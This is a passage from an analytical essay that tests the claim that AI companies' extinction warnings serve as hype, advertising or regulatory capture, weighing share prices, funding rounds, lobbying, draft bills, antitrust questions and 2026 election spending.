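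Seymour accepts the researchers' good faith. His charge doesn't require anyone to be lying, so evidence that the speakers are honest doesn't count against it. A sincere speaker may even advertise AI better, since listeners discount what a salesman tells them. Seymour's examples of earlier warnings include one from Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, who said that climate change would not kill everyone but that AI could make humanity extinct.

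Hype means an inflated claim, so the charge of criti-hype fails if the claim about the technology's power is roughly accurate. Seymour's case depends heavily on his view that language models have no goals of their own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published two days after Coxon's resignation, offers a reason why an accurate warning might sound inflated. The laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data from later ones months in advance. This exclusive access would also help a company that was exaggerating, because outsiders can't check its claims about a model they have never used.

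Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a better-documented case of exaggeration. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a document describing a model's training, failures and safety problems. The card included an alarming story about the model's behaviour, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have retold to large audiences. The card left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. No law required OpenAI to publish the card, and the article suggests that the company may have made its product sound scarier than it was because such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy".

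The omission made the model look more independent than it was, which would help sell it. We can only guess whether anyone at OpenAI intended this, since safety researchers also tend to shorten a story to its most worrying part. The linguist Emily Bender made the general complaint to the BBC this spring. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender regards the companies' warnings as another example of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

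### A funding round and a prospectus

Seventeen days after Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* says the timing was "not coincidental" and calls the essay a pitch deck, the set of slides that founders show to investors.

The magazine interprets Amodei's claims as also having a commercial meaning. If AI is the most consequential technology in history, investors will want to own some of it. Anthropic's claim to be the responsible developer sets it apart from competitors, and the claim that China is catching up makes investing in Anthropic feel patriotic. In the essay, Amodei supports transparency laws, cooperation between companies, research into how models work, and progressive taxation. The magazine considers these remedies too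 modest for someone who really believed that AI might destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

Seventeen days is a short time to raise $30 billion. Investors usually negotiate deals that large for weeks or months, so most of them had probably decided to invest before the essay appeared. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue would have interested them anyway.

Coincidences are also common when a company often issues warnings and often raises money. If its leaders published a prominent warning every two months, about 28 per cent of days (17 of every 61 or so) would fall within 17 days after a warning, so more than a quarter of funding rounds would follow a warning that closely even if the two were unrelated. The New Republic itself gives another example. On one day in the spring, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was seeking tens of billions of dollars more, and Axios reported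 the company's latest warning about AI that builds its own successors. To show that the warnings brought in money, a critic would have to compare many funding rounds, including those of companies that never warn.

The magazine's charge is also in tension with its own theory of the industry, which is that the people building AI could not stop if they wanted to, because staff would leave for competitors, investors would sue and valuations would "crater". If that is right, the warnings are good for business only as long as nobody acts on them.

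Amodei's essay also addresses the subject that most interests economic populists. Two of its five categories of danger are economic disruption and the extreme concentration of wealth. Some people in the industry have become very rich. The New Republic cites a report that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares for a total of $6.6 billion, or about $11 million each on average. These sales are strong evidence that the employees gain from AI, but not that they gain from the warnings.

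Critics also cite Anthropic's prospectus, which devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. Alberto Toscano writes in *In These Times* that the filing doesn't refute Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction.

American securities law explains most of this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably think important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who sue over an omission don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Courts are also less likely to hold a company liable for an optimistic forecast if a specific warning accompanied it. Lawyers therefore have much more reason to add risks than to remove them. The lists were so long that in 2020 the SEC began requiring a short summary of any that run past 15 pages.

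Anthropic's chief executive and one of its senior researchers had publicly warned of catastrophe, so the company could hardly have left the risk out of its filing. An investor who lost money after a disaster would have quoted Amodei's essays in court. The omission of Hubinger's figure means little, because companies don't normally use a prospectus to confirm or deny their employees' personal estimates. The 93-page risk section would be better evidence of salesmanship if it were much longer or more dramatic than those of comparable companies, but Toscano doesn't make that comparison.

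### Share prices in September 2026

If extinction warnings sell AI, shares in AI companies should rise when the warnings are loudest. The best day to check is Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown and Sam Altman and Musk made statements supporting it.

Most of the closing figures below come from 第一财经 and the Associated Press report by Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The figures for the two Korean companies come from 凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC coverage. The last four rows are prices from that morning in New York, reported in Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

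| Company | Role in AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Processors | −3.4% |
| AMD | Processors | −4.4% |
| Broadcom | Processors | −4.8% |
| Micron | Memory | −5.3% |
| SK hynix | Memory | more than −6% |
| Samsung | Memory | more than −4% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −7.3% |
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| SpaceX | Model developer | −2% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Cloud company and model developer | nearly +2% (morning) |
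| Microsoft | Cloud company | +1.6% (morning) |
| Meta | Model developer | +1.4% (morning) |
| Amazon | Cloud company | −1.6% (morning) |

Companies that sell AI equipment lost heavily, with Nvidia alone losing $176.6 billion in market value in a day. Three of the four big buyers of that equipment gained, at least in the morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slows, cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the income from those they already have. Their spending would fall while their revenue kept rising. Amazon's cash flow surged in the same way when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic.

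According to Luria, the cloud companies' shares rose because investors expected them to spend less on AI. If he is right, the gain, which came right after a warning, had nothing to do with making AI look powerful.

Other bad news reached the markets that day. Saudi Arabia had shut a strategic pipeline, and Brent crude oil settled at $105.68 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 per cent, which makes shares less attractive. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise two days later at 88 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). These pressures affect nearly all companies, yet the S&P 500 lost only 0.5 per cent, and more of its shares rose than fell. Something particular to AI hardware must account for most of the difference, and fear of an AI slowdown is the obvious candidate.

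Investors had also begun to doubt the price of AI shares before Amodei wrote anything. Nvidia fell 8.3 per cent over the five trading days after 4 September. The Monday was the fifth of those days, and the shares had already fallen about 5 per cent by then, perhaps partly because of Coxon's resignation on 8 September and partly because they were already very expensive. Some of the losses were also temporary. AMD rose 3.48 per cent early on Tuesday (International Business Times, *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover*, 2026), which left it about 1 per cent below its price before the weekend.

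These figures rule out any simple claim that the September warnings enriched the whole industry. They are weaker evidence against the advertising theory, because Amodei's warning came with a request to slow down, which would mean fewer orders for chips. Investors could have been impressed by the warning but alarmed by the request. The January essay asked for much less, and Anthropic had no trouble raising money after it.

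Anthropic and OpenAI, the two firms critics accuse most often, had no publicly traded shares in September. SoftBank's shares are the nearest substitute for OpenAI's, but their fall has a second explanation, since Altman had said that weekend that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027. Anthropic's listing in November went extremely well, so the warnings had not scared investors off. But those investors had also seen its revenue multiply, which was reason enough to buy.

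Analysts disagreed about whether a slowdown would happen. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, thought that Meta and others would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Chinese companies would not slow down. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a halt to training.

### What investors and customers respond to

Nvidia's share price offers some evidence that investors respond more to sales forecasts than to extinction warnings. On 27 August, after the company forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for its 2028 financial year, its shares rose 8.7 per cent. Its market value increased by $441.5 billion, two and a half times what it lost on 14 September in response to the warnings.

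Second-hand reports of what investors say about the warnings point against the advertising theory. In June, The State of AI repeated Newport's claim that some of the more sober investors had privately asked founders to stop frightening the customers they needed. The article argues that danger attracts people who want to be early but repels a purchasing manager who might lose their job for choosing a reckless supplier. It says the warnings worked while the companies were selling a vision but became a liability once they were selling software to businesses.

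The same article cites a Quinnipiac poll from March, in which 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year before. The companies' warnings may have contributed to that change, and so may rising power bills and bad experiences with chatbots. Businesses still bought AI in record amounts, so either public opinion matters little to them or the products are useful enough to outweigh it.

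All this evidence is thin. A good survey would ask the people who approve AI purchases what persuaded them and include extinction warnings among the possible answers. Even then, few managers would admit to choosing a supplier because its warnings frightened them.

### When a warning would pay

Alexander calls the advertising theory "clearly false", along with the claims about distraction and regulatory capture. He argues in part that if the plots were real, "they would be incredibly dumb". A government that believes a product may kill everyone has an excellent reason to ban it, so a company that encourages the belief risks being shut down. The people who signed the demand for a ban on superintelligence took the warnings as a reason for one.

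Whether it would be foolish to warn of extinction in order to sell AI depends on how much the warning adds to sales and how much it raises the chance of a costly law. In an invented example, a company expects a profit of $100 billion over five years, or $30 billion if a strict law passes, perhaps one that limits the training of new models. If the company keeps quiet, the law has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the company's expected profit is 95 per cent of $100 billion plus 5 per cent of $30 billion, or $96.5 billion. If it warns of extinction, its profit without the law rises to $110 billion, but the law becomes more likely.

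| Chance of the law after a warning | Expected profit after a warning | Compared with keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (unchanged) | $106 billion | +$9.5 billion |
| 10% | $102 billion | +$5.5 billion |
| 17% | $96.4 billion | about the same |
| 25% | $90 billion | −$6.5 billion |
| 50% | $70 billion | −$26.5 billion |

The warning pays as long as it raises the chance of the law from 5 per cent to no more than about 17 per cent. More generally, it pays when

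(1 − *q*) × *G* > (*q* − *p*) × *L*

where *G* is the extra profit from the warning, *L* is what the law would cost a company that had kept quiet, and *p* and *q* are the chances of the law without and with the warning. If the law shut the company down completely, the break-even point would drop from 17 per cent to about 14.

So the plot would not always be dumb. An executive confident that Washington would do nothing could enjoy the publicity at little risk, and in September 2026 Donald Trump was playing down any need for his government to restrain AI. But that executive would be wise to stop at the warning, whereas Amodei went on to ask for a slowdown and outside supervision, which raises *q* without making the product look any more powerful. The critics' best reply is Luria's observation that nobody had stopped training, because a company can safely ask for a slowdown it doesn't expect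 to happen.

Another problem with the claim that extinction warnings help sell AI is that such warnings advertise every company's AI, including that of rivals who said nothing. A law limiting the most capable models, however, would fall hardest on the few companies that make them. A company gains from the publicity mainly if it can also persuade customers that it is the safe supplier, and The New Republic considers this claim to safety the most commercially useful part of Amodei's message.

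Alexander's objection applies only to the claim that companies intend their warnings to raise sales. Companies whose leaders sincerely fear extinction will warn of it whether or not that pays, and if the warnings happen to raise sales, Seymour's claim is still true. The objection also assumes that the law would hurt the company that gave the warning. Suppose the law held back competitors too, and so left that company with $80 billion instead of $30 billion. The warning would then pay even if it raised the chance of the law from 5 per cent to about 36 per cent. If the law left the company better off than having no law, the warning would pay however likely it made the law. That may be why, as Alexander observes, the most popular cynical explanation for the warnings is regulatory capture.

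## The claim that extinction warnings lead to rules that favour large firms

Regulatory capture should leave more written evidence than distraction or salesmanship. If AI companies used the fear of extinction to get rules that suit them, there should be signs of it in their draft bills, lobbying letters and political donations, and in the laws that followed.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

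The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. They may ask the government for subsidies, fixed prices, help against substitute products, or limits on new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938.

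Industries tend to win disputes over regulation because each firm has a lot at stake and each customer has very little. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses a dollar, which is too little to justify writing to a senator, while each company gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained in 1983 why the public often accepts rules that serve private interests. His example was the American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws out of religious conviction. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't have to meet or agree, and politicians could help the bootleggers while giving the Baptists' reasons for the laws.

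In this version of capture, extinction warnings can lead to rules that favour large firms even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who sell no AI models, could be the Baptists, and a company whose founders fear extinction could be Baptist and bootlegger at once. Bootleggers want the shops shut on Sundays, but not an effective ban on drinking, which would ruin them. The useful evidence of capture is therefore a provision that helps the company and that a sincere campaigner would have no reason to request.

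AI companies could benefit from regulation in two ways. Demanding rules could keep out smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, a barrier critics call a moat. A weak national law could also override stricter state laws and so limit how strict regulation can be. Most accusations concern the moat. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), for example, carried a headline saying that Dario Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

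### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Writing a safety plan, testing a model and reporting incidents cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose complying with a law costs a developer $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first if the law covers every developer and then if it exempts those with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
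|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | nothing |
| $100 million | 10% | nothing |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The last row is close to OpenAI's revenue in the autumn of 2026. Without a threshold, the smallest company would probably have to close or sell itself, while the cost would be negligible for the largest. The threshold protects small companies but not medium-sized ones. A company with $600 million in revenue pays a share of its revenue 67 times as large as OpenAI's, and one that grows from $499 million to $501 million becomes liable for the full $10 million.

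California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of this kind. Its main duty, publishing a plan for preventing catastrophes, applies to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Smaller companies that train such a model have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the news site The Paypers, the law also covers developers above $500 million. They must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

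Anthropic's main competitors are OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which are all far above the threshold and could easily pay $10 million. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are exempt. These laws therefore offer little protection from competition. A populist could more reasonably complain that they are weak. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

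### What Amodei proposed in September and November

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. In the first, each leading developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. The precedent is the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

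In the second step, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. In the third step, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This condition has an innocent explanation, since a company won't slow down if it expects to lose its customers by doing so. But a rule that preserves every company's commercial position also preserves the leader's, and according to Karpf the leader was Anthropic.

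Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put more weight on legislation, and set out five principles for it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
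- Every leading developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

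A company seeking protection from competitors would hardly need most of these proposals. Under them, the government could stop Anthropic's products, and the company would remain open to lawsuits and accept stricter state laws. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had found little support outside Anthropic by the start of December.

Amodei's call for a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a cheap model on the output of an expensive one, fits Yandle's pattern better. He wants the crackdown, along with tighter export controls on chips, to stop China from catching up during a slowdown. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, so a safety campaigner might want to stop it. It also lets competitors undercut Anthropic, so Anthropic would profit from a crackdown even if no model were dangerous.

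#### How the waiting period would work

Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger model to build the next one. This would probably slow the leader most. For example, if a company's existing model lets its researchers do two months' work in one month and its new model would let them do three, they would complete six months' work during a 90-day wait instead of nine. A competitor with only the older kind of model would complete six either way, so the wait would make the leader's advantage three months' work smaller than it would otherwise be.

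The competitor may also have to wait when it builds a model as strong as the leader's, depending on how a law would define "significantly greater capabilities". If the law compared each model with the company's own previous one, every company would have to wait. If it compared each model with the best in the industry, only the leading company would. Neither definition would protect the leader well from competitors, though a wait that applied to everyone would leave the companies in roughly the same order.

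Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggested for the law. It also delayed training its next model from November to January. These delays put Anthropic at a disadvantage against fast-moving competitors, but it chose their length and can abandon them.

### Whether a joint slowdown would be a cartel

In These Times quotes the journalist Steve Howell, who describes Amodei's strategy as forming a cartel with the other large developers "so that they work at the same pace" while regulation holds back newer competitors.

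The economic logic is plausible. Each developer spends billions because the others do. If all of them slowed down equally, they would keep their relative positions, spend less on research, and sell their existing models for longer. Customers would wait longer for better products.

Competitors have been accused of slowing down a technology together before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls for years. The companies settled without admitting it. The car makers were allegedly holding back a safety measure, whereas the AI companies say they want time to develop safety measures.

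The main American law against cartels is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Lawfare explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few types whatever the justification, and an agreement to restrict output can be one of them. A detailed agreement among developers about when to release products could look like an agreement to restrict output.

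A lawsuit is already testing this claim. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The statements are awkward for the defendants but weak proof of a cartel, because praising a competitor's essay isn't the same as agreeing to do what it recommends.

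Reports differ on how wide an exemption the companies want. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad one that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, calls the exemptions in Amodei's plan narrow and limited to specific safety discussions. A narrow exemption might let companies tell each other about a dangerous behaviour they had found in their models, while a broad one might let them decide together how good next year's products would be.

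Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Defenders of cooperation have a fairly good answer to the legal problem. Another Lawfare article proposes safe harbours, which would give limited protection to companies that cooperate on safety. Congress could model them on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Alternatively, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise to judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. Some lawyers may think neither step is necessary. One position that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its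 contributors was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

The cartel charge is also much weaker against a law than against an agreement between companies. If Congress set the waiting period, companies wouldn't have to agree with each other and wouldn't need an exemption. Amodei's November proposals mostly take this route, but they leave open who writes the law. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

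Evaluators can have commercial interests too. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead evaluations of Anthropic's models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Zhou objects that Accenture also helps businesses and governments to use AI. Accountants have the same conflict of interest when they audit the companies that pay them, and governments usually deal with it by licensing auditors and punishing bad ones. Anthropic's proposals on licensing have been inconsistent.

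### The bill Anthropic showed to Congress

On 16 October, between Amodei's two essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is the best evidence for the claim that AI companies are shaping regulation in their own favour, though it supports the idea that they want to limit how strict the rules can be, rather than the idea that they want rules that keep out smaller competitors.

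Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the draft bill's main test, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

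*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on the most advanced AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to be licensed and would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

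To stop a dangerous model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the AI safety group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

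Several of these provisions would protect Anthropic from both state legislatures and the federal government, and a sincere campaigner would have no reason to request them. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worried more that the government would enforce rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The fear had some basis, since Hashim says a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company. That makes the draft easier to understand, but capture theory predicts that companies will protect themselves.

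Hashim praises the draft's stricter provisions on company security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also retreated quickly. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the bill, and six weeks later Amodei was arguing that federal law should mostly be a floor. AI safety advocates, many of whom believe the extinction warnings, forced the retreat. Critics who see the warnings as a tool of the companies have to explain why people who believe in the danger objected to the draft.

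OpenAI's proposal had a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, studied the framework that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's in June. It found that OpenAI gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring danger, setting thresholds or assessing models. Together with Anthropic's October draft, this suggests that relief from state laws was among the things the companies had thought through most carefully.

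### Firms that sought rules and firms that fought them

OpenAI comes closest to asking for rules in public while resisting them in private, the pattern that the intent version of the claim requires. On 16 May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two weeks later, he signed the extinction statement. In June, *Time* published Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), which drew on European Commission documents. OpenAI had told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties under the EU's planned AI Act. The version that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat them as high-risk by default.

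OpenAI had made its written case in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released and eight months before the extinction statement, so it was not using that statement to influence the drafting. It was making the ordinary business argument that the law should regulate uses of a model and not the model itself. The episode does show that OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation depended on how much the regulation would burden it.

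Kayser-Bril believes the warnings protected companies from the AI Act, which threatened their profits, and points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. But the companies that fought hardest over the Act in its last stage were not the ones warning of extinction. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to regulate the makers of large models only through codes of conduct. They were partly protecting their own developers, especially the French start-up Mistral, whose leaders dismiss the extinction warnings. The final Act still imposed binding duties on the makers of the most capable models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had not done.

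SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was a clearer test of the claim. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. The threshold spared small companies, so a developer that wanted rules to keep out smaller rivals would have had little to gain. The next year, the leading developers had to decide whether to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to meet the AI Act's duties for large models.

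| Company | Had its leader signed a 2023 warning? | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Asked for a weaker bill, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Yes, the head of its AI laboratory | Opposed | Signed |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Yes, the pause letter | Elon Musk supported it | Signed only the chapter on safety |
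| Meta | No | Opposed | Refused |

Two of the four companies whose leaders had given a warning opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that safety was a matter for federal law, although no federal law existed or was close to passing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models based only on their size and not on how people would use them.

Companies that warn of extinction do not reliably support regulation, but they have supported it more than companies that don't. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules. Amodei opposed this in the *New York Times*, and the Senate struck out the provision by 99 votes to 1. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's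 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois act is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits cost more than publishing a plan, so Anthropic was supporting more than the rules it already followed.

Europe's later retreat on the AI Act affected the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties for the most capable models had already taken effect and stayed in place.

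A critic could fairly say that this is what the distraction argument predicts, since Europe kept its rules on catastrophe and delayed those on present harms. But the companies that requested the pause complained of cost and complexity, and those complaints did not depend on the extinction warnings.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

American companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections by funding two opposing networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

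Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go to elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees its remaining money for campaigns.

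The two networks spent most of their money, $50.7 million, on the primaries. More than $20 million of that went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

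Public anger then seems to have scared the networks away from contested races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool, of the watchdog group Public Citizen, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In the largest competitive race they entered, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

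AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and cryptocurrency money together and finds that the side those industries backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, at a cost of $74.7 million. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise found that groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. It was a bad year for Republicans, so the results don't prove that the money hurt the candidates it supported. Candidates in safe seats will also remember who supported them.

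Capture theory predicts that an industry will lobby as a bloc for its members' shared interests. The AI industry instead split, with OpenAI's president funding one side and Anthropic's chief executive funding the other. Andreessen and Horowitz, the largest donors to the side against strict rules, reject the extinction warnings. Their spending is ordinary corporate lobbying of the kind Stigler described, and it does not rely on those warnings.

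### Favourable, weak or strict

Judging by existing laws, the warnings led to somewhat stricter rules. SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law and Europe's duties for the most capable models all fall mainly on the largest developers, and legislators probably wouldn't have written them without the fear of catastrophe. None of them requires new competitors to obtain a licence. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Amodei's defence that such proposals are meant to put the leading companies at a disadvantage. That is roughly true of the laws passed so far, though the disadvantage is small.

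The same laws rely on published plans and million-dollar fines, which are a weak response if, as the warnings say, there is a serious chance that a product will kill everyone. There is even less regulation at federal level, where the companies that wanted no rules have done better than those that asked for them. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

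The ceiling could still prove the capture charge true. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, although Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. A compromise that the president would sign might well override the state laws and replace them with something closer to Anthropic's October draft than to Amodei's November essay. Fear of extinction would then have helped the companies escape the strictest rules they face in the United States. Anthropic's lobbying on the ceiling in 2027 will be better evidence of its motives than anything Amodei has published.

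## The people who give the warnings and their financial interests

The intent version of the distraction argument assumes that people warn of extinction because it makes money for them or their employers. This is most plausible for company heads, whose wealth rises and falls with their companies. But the same warning comes from their employees, from people who put shares at risk by leaving, and from academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

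### What the speakers stand to gain

Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which investors valued at nearly $2.2 trillion in early December 2026, so he has a financial interest in almost anything he says about AI. Employees of model developers usually own shares too. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They warned that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked for tools to slow it down, though a slowdown would not obviously raise the value of their shares.

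Some employees have a different interest. Evan Hubinger works on making AI safe, and public fear makes that work more important and easier to fund. Virologists who warn about pandemics benefit in the same way, but few people conclude from this that the danger isn't real.

Former employees are harder to accuse of greed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later backed down, so he did not lose the money, but he could not have known that when he refused. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic ten weeks before its listing, also gave up millions. People who leave a start-up usually keep the shares they have already earned, so Coxon may still have gained something from the listing, though less than by staying.

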